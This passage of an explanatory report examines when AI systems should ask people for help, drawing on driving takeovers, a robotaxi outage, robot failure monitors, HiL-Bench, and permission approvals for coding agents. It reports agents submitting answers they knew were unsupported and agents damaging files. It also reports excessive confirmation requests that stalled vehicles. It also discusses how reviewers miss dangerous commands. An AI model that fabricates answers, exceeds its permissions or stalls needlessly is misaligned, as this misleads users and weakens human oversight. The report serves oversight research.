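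An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that the UN regulation's 10 seconds is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit. One review they cite concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate, and another that less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver.

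The 0.58-second difference between having a request and having none also covers only people who noticed the problem and acted, so it understates the danger of a missing request. A driver who is reading when the car misjudges a lane marking may notice nothing until the car leaves its lane. As with a silent failure in a software tool, an escalation sequence can't help because it never starts. Under the UN regulation, a single perception error without an equipment failure shouldn't create a hazard, and it is up to the manufacturer to show how its design prevents this.

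### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis send questions to remote staff. Companies differ in how much these staff monitor or control the vehicle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo's staff answer questions from the driving software. The software normally keeps control of the car and uses the answer to decide what to do next.

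This arrangement resembles a software agent's request for help more than a motorway takeover does, because the person answers a question instead of steering, and one person can serve many vehicles. The trigger may also be closer to the system's own confidence. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do.

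On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the same explanation from the company. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over.

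According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. It declined to say how long the vehicles had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has.

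It is therefore impossible to calculate how many vehicles stalled because they were waiting for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Some cars may have been unable to reach anyone as a result, and others may have been stuck behind stalled vehicles. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others. It argues that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff treat each vehicle as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

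Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", and the evidence supports that view. Each request might have made sense on a normal day, when a failed traffic light is a local problem and an answer comes quickly. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Its main technical fix was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Under the cost rule, this is better than telling the cars to ask less often. An outside report of a power outage makes it more likely that a signal that looks dark is actually out, rather than working but misread by the camera. The car's estimate of success then rises because it has better evidence, and fewer cases fall below the threshold.

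### What carries over to software agents

The driving regulations, the driving studies and the reports on the outage don't cover language-model agents, so any lesson for the refund agent is an inference from a different field.

The first lesson is that the agent needs a safe fallback in case nobody answers. The refund agent could hold the payment, keep the ticket open and tell the customer that a colleague will reply. But stopping isn't always safe. A robotaxi that stops at an intersection can block an ambulance, and a travel agent that stops between cancelling one flight and booking the next leaves the traveller without a seat. So before the agent starts, the developer has to choose a safe stopping point for each stage of the task.

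The agent also has to ask early enough. For planned events, the UN regulation's rule counts back from the event, and a software agent can do the same. Suppose the payment service will discard an idempotency key at noon, after which a retry could pay the customer twice. If colleagues may take three hours to answer and the agent needs ten minutes to check the state and retry, it should ask by 8:50.

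The car checks that the driver is available before it requests a takeover, and that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention before it treats the handover as complete. Filing a ticket includes neither check, but a harness could add similar ones by confirming that a reviewer is on duty before it allows an irreversible step, and by keeping the case on hold until a named person accepts it.

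The outage in San Francisco is most relevant to the number of people who answer. External checks can fail for many agents at once because they share a cause. Suppose a shop's agents handle 600 refunds an hour and normally ask about 5% of them, or 30. Two colleagues who need three minutes per question can answer 40 an hour. If the payment service then goes down and every refund times out, 600 questions arrive each hour. When $\lambda$ questions arrive per hour and staff can answer $k$, a question that arrives $t$ hours after the outage began has to wait about

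$$\frac{(\lambda - k)\,t}{k}$$

hours. After one hour, that is $560/40 = 14$ hours. The shop would need 30 colleagues to keep up.

One answer can settle questions from many software agents, which isn't possible with stalled cars. If the harness groups requests by cause, a colleague can decide once to hold all the refunds until the payment service recovers. The colleague shouldn't tell the agents to resend them all, since some may already have gone through. Grouping also requires a reliable signal of the shared cause, such as the service's status page. Questions about which kettle broke would still need separate answers.

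Waiting also raises the cost of a question. If that cost goes from 2 to 6 in the refund example, the confidence below which the agent should ask falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But for an irreversible payment during an outage, holding the money would usually be better than acting on such low confidence, if the customer can wait.

The response times from driving don't apply to requests from an AI agent. A driver has seconds to act and can see the road, while a colleague may need several minutes to read a case and sees only what the agent or the harness provides. The effect of a handheld device also doesn't apply to office work, because it depends largely on moving the arms. It is more plausible that reviewers, like drivers, make worse decisions when they have too little time, but the driving studies can't show how much time a refund reviewer needs.

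A car also has to keep moving safely during the handover. A software agent can usually pause, although pausing doesn't stop a payment request it has already sent.

The biggest difference is how narrow the driving task is. A lane-keeping system works only on certain roads and below a set speed, so its designers can list most of the conditions that should end automated driving. A refund agent's task is almost as narrow, with a payment limit, a return period and a fixed set of tools. An assistant asked to "sort out my travel" has no such limits, so its developer can write fewer checks in advance and must rely more on the agent to recognise when it needs help.

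## How do robots decide when to ask for help?

A household robot's task is broader than a lane-keeping car's because people give it instructions in ordinary language. If someone asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, no sensor can show which bowl the person meant. The metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method that uses a language model's confidence in its next action to decide when to ask. The developer chooses a success rate in advance, and the robot asks often enough to reach it.

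### From confidence scores to a question

KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability it gives to each letter. Scoring whole sentences would work less well because their probability depends on their length.
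3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining options or stops the robot.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a calibration sample of $N$ cases with known answers. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, and $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The software then keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

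Suppose that in nine calibration cases the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 to the correct option. Each case's score is one minus that probability, and the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the relevant score is at position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. The eighth score is 0.70, so the probability threshold is $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$.

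| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the cereal bowl in the microwave" | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Acts |

If the developer accepts a failure rate of only 0.1, the ninth score applies and the threshold falls to 0.15. The robot then asks about the cereal bowl too.

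### What does the guarantee cover?

If new cases come from the same source as the calibration sample, the options KnowNo keeps include the correct one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The robot then succeeds at that rate if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

This probability is an average over new cases and over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the samples they might have drawn. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. Labelling the examples took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer ones.

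The guarantee applies to the robot's overall success rate, not to each request. A robot could get 85 clear requests right and 15 unclear ones wrong, and still meet a target of 85%. The guarantee also no longer applies if the robot moves to a kitchen with different objects or kinds of requests.

Conformal prediction also doesn't limit the number of questions a robot asks. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model favoured options D and E over A and B. KnowNo still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a better model. Like recalibration in software agents, conformal prediction can correct for a poor signal but can't improve how that signal ranks the options.

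Errors accumulate in tasks with several steps, so KnowNo scores a whole task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. This makes the target apply to the whole task.

### How often did KnowNo ask?

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given, and a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that added options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reached a set level. They tuned this rule to choose the right action as often as KnowNo, so the main difference was how often the robot asked for help.

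| Task | Trigger | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the completion rate on the sorting task, but KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of those trials. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so the robot should need to ask less often in ordinary use.

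Later papers try to reduce the number of questions by improving the model's scores. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options above the threshold, and reports that this led to fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Lin and colleagues also describe work that distinguishes uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by difficulty, as Matsnev did for software agents.

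In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, probably because it sometimes failed to carry out the right action, for example by missing a grasp. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover such failures, so detecting them requires a signal from the robot's movements.

### Monitors that watch the robot move

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to sensor readings. If the force on the gripper suddenly falls, the robot has probably dropped what it was holding. A position check can detect a robot that is stuck. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used a rule that alerts a person when an exploring robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covers no new ground in 10 seconds.

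Fixed rules are harder to write for the many ways a robot can fumble an object. Many newer robots use a *policy*, a trained model that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into movements. The probabilities a policy assigns to its own outputs are a poor guide to failure. *SAFE* (2025) compared them with a detector trained on the policy's internal activity during successful and failed runs. With two policies on new simulated tasks, the best measure based on output probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the two versions of the detector. The detector gets its input from the policy, so it isn't an external check, but it learned from real outcomes.

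*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how much the policy's possible next movements vary. It normally raises an alarm only if both signals are high. The paper tests FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel.

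In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a surgical robot on two simulated and two real tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, learns from successful runs to predict what the camera should show after each movement, and raises an alarm if the real image doesn't match that prediction.

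| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold, either signal enough | 100% | 95% | 2% of the maximum run length |
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

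The false alarm rate here is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. If a robot failed in 5% of its runs, FIPER with the sensitive threshold would raise about seven false alarms for each failure it caught, and FoMo-FD would raise about one for every two failures it caught. The methods were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show that FoMo-FD is better. The researchers also caused 230 of the 320 surgical failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or freezing the camera image, and such failures may be easier to detect than natural ones.

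Both monitors use conformal prediction, as KnowNo does, but to limit false alarms. They calibrate on successful runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. Römer and colleagues set the limit between 1% and 10%, but the measured false alarm rate with the conformal threshold was 16%. The guarantee covers only familiar conditions, and the tests also included objects with new sizes and positions, which probably explains much of the excess. The sensitive threshold has no such guarantee.

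### When is an alarm early enough?

FIPER's 30% shows how far into the run the alarm came, but not how long before the failure. Detection time is also not enough to judge a monitor, since one that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have a perfect detection time and be useless, while one that waited until the end could be very accurate but too late to help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a late false alarm from a model that judged progress from a single image and reported failure simply because the time limit had run out. Judging from video greatly reduced the model's false alarms. Together with a check for erratic movements, the video monitor detected every failure and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

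To measure warning time properly, researchers have to mark when each failure begins. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this in *FailureSpot* by inspecting runs frame by frame. They give two examples in which SAFE's alarm came too early or too late. They blame SAFE's training, which labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even when the robot is still doing well.

An alarm before a failure begins may predict it correctly, or it may be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29% to 38% of one monitor's alarms on two sets of simulated tasks came before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% of another's. Results on physical robots are less certain. The study's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.84 on a real robot, but there were so few failures that the uncertainty interval ran from 0.64 to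 1.00.

An alarm one second after a failure is early enough when a robot drops a spoon, because the robot can pick it up again, but if a surgical tool tears tissue, the damage may already be done by then.

### The wrong bowl and the dropped bowl

A robot can use its confidence in the plan to judge whether it has chosen the right action, and a monitor of its movement to check whether that action is working.

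| Problem | Confidence in the plan | Execution monitor |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear which bowl the person means | Can reveal it before the robot moves | Usually can't, because moving the wrong bowl looks normal |
| The bowl slips from the gripper | Can't reveal it | Can reveal it as or after it happens |
| The instruction is clear, but the robot picks the wrong object | Misses it if the model is confidently wrong | Can reveal it if the monitor knows the instruction |

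In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited failed runs of a robot policy in simulated kitchens and estimated that the robot chose the wrong target or lost track of the task in 43% of them. In one run, it was supposed to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber but picked up a knife.

Shen and colleagues added a harness in which GPT-6 Astra compares camera images with the instruction, by default after every eight seconds of movement. The harness raises an alert if the robot goes too long without moving closer to its current target or completing the current phase. GPT-6 Astra can then reword the instruction or, as a last resort, briefly control the arm through a short program.

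With the harness, the success rate on 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. Of the 85 runs that had failed without the harness, 37 succeeded with it, but 11 of the 115 that had succeeded without it failed. In a separate review, 22 of 35 failed attempts still didn't reach their goal after the harness intervened. Those would be natural cases to hand to a person, but this harness hands control only to another model.

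### Do people get fewer questions?

Better monitors can reduce the number of questions. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they checked photos of objects it had found. In one session, the fixed rule on movement and new ground triggered alerts to the supervisors. In another, a trained model triggered them, using estimates of how well the robot would manage alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

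| Alerts | Alerts in 10 minutes | Alerts that led to useful help | Area explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 569 m² |
| Fixed rule | 17.0 | 47% | 596 m² |
| Trained model | 10.7 | 63% | 678 m² |

The participants also reported the lowest workload with the trained model. This fits the cost rule, under which asking isn't worthwhile if the person is unlikely to do better than the machine. But most participants were novices, and the study covered only one kind of task.

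A robot can also come to need less help by learning from the help it has already received. *ARMADA* (2025) had people take over when a detector signalled a failure, then retrained the policy. Over three rounds, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an older system. ARMADA started from a higher rate, so it had more room to improve.

Neither study measures what happens when a robot uses both confidence in its plan and an execution monitor. Using both wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests are ambiguous and the robot drops something in 10 of the others. The robot would ask 20 times with a perfect confidence check, 10 times with a perfect monitor, and 30 times with both. The extra questions would prevent or repair more failures, so a fair comparison has to count both questions and failures. *Safe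 Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting how often people intervene, along with the success rate and how the researchers calibrated the detector.

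## What can trigger deference when no verifier exists?

A force sensor can detect that a robot has dropped a bowl, but not which bowl the person wanted. A software agent has the same difficulty when only a person knows the answer. An analyst may ask how many "quick pit stops" a racing team made without defining "quick". A request about "countries in the Middle East" is ambiguous because people draw the region's borders differently. A request for figures on northern California that names schools in southern California contradicts itself. In each case, the agent can write a valid query that runs without an error and still report a number the person didn't want.

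These examples come from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 300 tasks with such gaps.

### How HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask

Half of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, and the other half are database questions that the agent must turn into SQL. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then removed or obscured information to create three to five *blockers* per task, each of which prevents a correct solution. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. The agent can't find the answers in its files, and the annotators avoided common defaults that an experienced developer could guess.

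Many blockers emerge only during the work. An agent may have to open the database before it finds seven similar rating columns, with nothing to indicate which one is the "overall" rating. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL request but not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. A form that collects every question before the agent starts would therefore miss most of the blockers.

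The agent asks questions through a tool. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing information if the question is about one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with *Ask-F1*. Precision $P$ is the share of questions that target a blocker, recall $R$ is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and

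$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 0.8 but its precision is only 0.08, so it scores 0.145. An agent that resolves the same four with five questions scores 0.8. The measure gives a missed blocker and a wasted question about the same weight, even when one does more harm than the other. In the refund example, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, so a shop would want to give recall more weight.

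The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information and then with only the option to ask for it.

| Model | Full information (SQL / software) | Must choose to ask (SQL / software) | Ask-F1 (SQL / software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 22.3% / 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 32.1% / 35.6% |
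| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 44.5% / 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 57.5% / 29.9% |

The drop is so large partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four SQL blockers, it would find all four in 14% of single attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to its actual 39.3%, so unasked questions can explain most of its drop on SQL tasks. A request with only one gap would go wrong much less often.

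HiL-Bench is also stricter than most workplaces because its tool rejects broad questions that a colleague might answer. It is more lenient in one respect, because every task contains blockers and so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone over a request that was already clear.

### Three ways of failing to ask

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the pattern of failure differed by model family. The GPT models seldom detected that information was missing. They asked one to two questions per task and proceeded on a wrong assumption. For example, when a request concerned mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

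Trinh and colleagues examined 20 SQL failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made up information, all from runs where it had no way to ask for help. In 9 of them (45%), Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The count was similar when Claude could ask (8 of 20), though the samples are small.

Gemini asked more questions on the SQL tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, but only 36% of them targeted a blocker. Many were too broad to get a useful answer.

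A harness could help with the second pattern by searching the model's reasoning for statements that the task is impossible and sending those cases to a person. It can't do this for the first pattern, because the reasoning contains no expressions of doubt.

Newer models do much better. An earlier version of Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ranked models by the share of tasks they solved when they had to choose whether to ask, and Claude Opus 4.7 was first with 27.7%. By October 2026, the leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder first with 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra third with 65.3. If the measure is still the same, the best score has nearly tripled within months. Some of the gain may come from training on similar problems, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

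### Agreement, judges and written guidelines

If no test can settle whether an answer is right, a developer can look for weaker signals. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) compares several on the same medical cases. In each case, an agent read a patient's history, requested examinations and made a diagnosis. The table shows each signal's AUROC for diverticulitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, in that order.

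| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model as judge | 0.77 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Agreement between 16 runs | 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Review against three guidelines | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.89 |
| Same review, with extra checks when uncertain | 0.98 / 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.91 |

Agreement between runs beat the judge in all six comparisons, and it needs neither a guideline nor labelled cases. It was weaker for the two harder diseases, where the model often repeated the same wrong diagnosis. Repeated errors are a particular problem when a request leaves a detail unspecified. If a model always interprets "quick" as under three seconds, all 16 runs will agree on that threshold even though the request didn't specify it.

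Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the runs use four different thresholds, the request probably doesn't specify one, and the agent should ask. A developer can therefore have the agent ask when runs disagree, without letting it act just because they agree.

A second model can flag an assumption that the first one made but did not state. In this test, the judge was the same model as the agent, so it may have missed the same errors. A different model might do better, but Advani found that judges can also rate an answer as successful because it is confidently worded. No judge has access to what the analyst meant by "quick", either.

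The guideline method, called GLEAN, gives the model outside knowledge to judge by. With one guideline, it works as follows:

1. The model rates each step of the agent's work from 0 to 1 by how well it fits a clinical guideline for the proposed diagnosis.
2. GLEAN converts each rating $s_i$ to log-odds and adds them up, giving earlier steps less weight:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} 0.5^{\,t-i} \log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}.$$

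3. A curve fitted to 100 runs with known diagnoses turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
4. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and also rates the steps against guidelines for two competing diagnoses.

For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 give $0.55 + 0.20 + 1.39 = 2.14$. The comparison in the last step matters because some good practice, such as taking a careful history, fits the guidelines for almost any disease. If the competing guidelines fit equally well, GLEAN lowers the rating.

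Much of the benefit seems to come from the guideline's content. The smaller model's AUROC with one guideline was 0.63 when the researchers supplied an empty placeholder, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text.

The results don't justify leaving out the doctor. Across the three diseases, half of the test diagnoses were right. Even with the extra checks, 11% to 13% of the diagnoses in the higher-scoring half were wrong. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs found the scores useful for deciding where to look, which is a more realistic use than replacing the doctor. But the study didn't measure whether the scores helped them catch more errors.

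GLEAN also depends on a detailed guideline and on past cases with known answers. A written procedure can't show an agent what a particular client wants, and GLEAN will give a low rating to a step that rightly departs from the guideline.

### Partial checks and later complaints

Invariants and similar partial checks can still rule out some wrong answers. The number of quick pit stops, for instance, can't exceed the total number of stops. If every right answer passes such a check and a share $f$ of the wrong ones also pass, a pass changes the chance of success from $p$ to

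$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, a pass raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.92 if 20% of wrong answers pass, but only to 0.72 if 90% do. The check on pit stops is close to the second case, because almost any threshold for "quick" would pass.

A customer's complaint or a decision reversed on appeal comes too late to help with that case, but a developer can use it as a label to recalibrate the trigger. However, people report some errors more often than others. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are too low and 50 too high. If 60% of the underpaid customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the shop sees 30 errors and concludes that the agent is right 97% of the time, when the true rate is 90%. The agent would then ask for help too rarely.

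The record is also incomplete for cases that went to a person, because nobody sees how the agent's own answer would have turned out. For those cases, the harness could save the agent's proposed answer and compare it with the person's decision.

### Requiring approval when the stakes are high

A developer can also ignore the agent's confidence and require approval for a whole class of actions, such as deleting records. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Meta similarly recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions before its models take them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*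 (2026).

The cost rule strongly supports such approvals. If a wrong action is 500 times as harmful as asking a question, the threshold is 99.8%, and reviewers would need about 1,500 error-free cases to confirm that a confidence score meets it. Few organisations have that many past cases of a rare, drastic action, so even a very high score is weak grounds for skipping approval. A fixed rule also works when the agent is confidently wrong, and it doesn't rely on the agent becoming more careful as the stakes rise, which the agents tested on AGENTABSTAIN generally failed to do.

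### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The researchers replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

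Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. The comparison counts dangerous commands caught but not harmless ones blocked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that automated permission systems miss some problems when requests are deliberately ambiguous. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low to make routine approval a reliable safeguard.

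The cost rule can include this weakness. If a reviewer catches a share $h$ of wrong actions and never rejects a right one, approval is worthwhile only when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{hL}.$$

With the refund costs of $L = 10$ and $c = 2$, a reviewer with $h = 0.136$ is never worth asking, because the right-hand side is negative. With $L = 1{,}000$, asking is still worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below 98.5%. So the objection applies to frequent approvals for cheap mistakes, but not to rare approvals for very expensive ones.

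Too many requests may also make the important ones less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates tired reviewers and finds that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer. It did not study real reviewers, but the experiment with the paid testers suggests the same thing.

Some users respond to the burden of approving each action by turning approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows any code in the script to run.

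A developer can reduce the number of permission prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. People can also approve a whole plan instead of every step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that users read the plans, but it isn't evidence that they catch dangerous mistakes more often, because they may be rejecting plans for reasons of taste.

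An organisation can test whether approval works by planting wrong proposals that the harness will block even if the reviewer accepts them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this test, along with records of how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

### Can an agent learn when to ask?

Ordinary training rewards an agent for completing tasks but doesn't necessarily teach it to notice that it is solving the wrong problem. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about.

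These numbers determine how readily the agent asks. In a task with four blockers, a useful new question receives a reward of $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance that the question addresses a blocker is above about 15%. A company whose experts are busy would need a larger penalty for wasted questions.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training, Ask-F1 on held-out tasks rose by 28 percentage points for SQL and 17 for software. The model also solved more tasks. Training on either domain alone improved its questions in the other, though the gains were smaller.

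The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The training and test tasks covered different subjects, but they contained the same three kinds of gap, created by the same process, and every task had several. The model could have partly learned to expect gaps in any task with this format. There were also only 30 test tasks per subject. To test whether the model can detect new kinds of gap, researchers could train it on missing facts and ambiguities, then test it on contradictions, with some complete requests mixed in.

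Another approach rewards a question for what its answer adds. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) compares the model's probability for the user's true goal $G$ before and after the clarification:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(G \mid \text{request, clarification}) - \log P(G \mid \text{request}).$$

If the answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The gain is 0 if the agent doesn't ask, and it can be negative if the question is distracting.

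*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward of this kind with a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. The model needed both, because the first reward alone led to useful but infrequent questions, and the bonus alone led to more questions that achieved less. However, the method requires labels that show which requests are ambiguous, and the simulated user always cooperates and answers accurately. The researchers tested it only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

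The October leaderboard suggests that much larger models can also become good at asking. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises that its models ask for clarification when needed. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from training on this skill and how much came from the models being more capable overall.

### Drafting a policy recommendation

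Suppose a city council asks an agent to recommend whether to close streets outside schools to cars at the start and end of the school day. The agent compares closures at all 12 schools with closures at the five that have the most accidents. The council could divide the work like this:

| Part of the draft | Check or trigger | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 12 closures at 25,000 each | Recalculate the total and compare it with the budget | The plan exceeds the budget |
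| Past accidents | Query the accident records again | Two official records disagree |
| Cited research | Open each source and find the supporting passage | The sources conflict on a point that matters |
| Legal limits | Check who controls each road and how much notice the law requires | The law is unclear |
| Whether "schools" includes nurseries | Ambiguous request | Before the agent starts the calculations |
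| Forecast injuries and delays | Compare several forecasts, then the real results | The recommendation changes from one forecast to another |
| Safety compared with convenience | Required by the type of decision | Always |

The agent can correct a wrong total or remove a citation that doesn't support its claim. It should ask about nurseries early because the answer affects every later figure.

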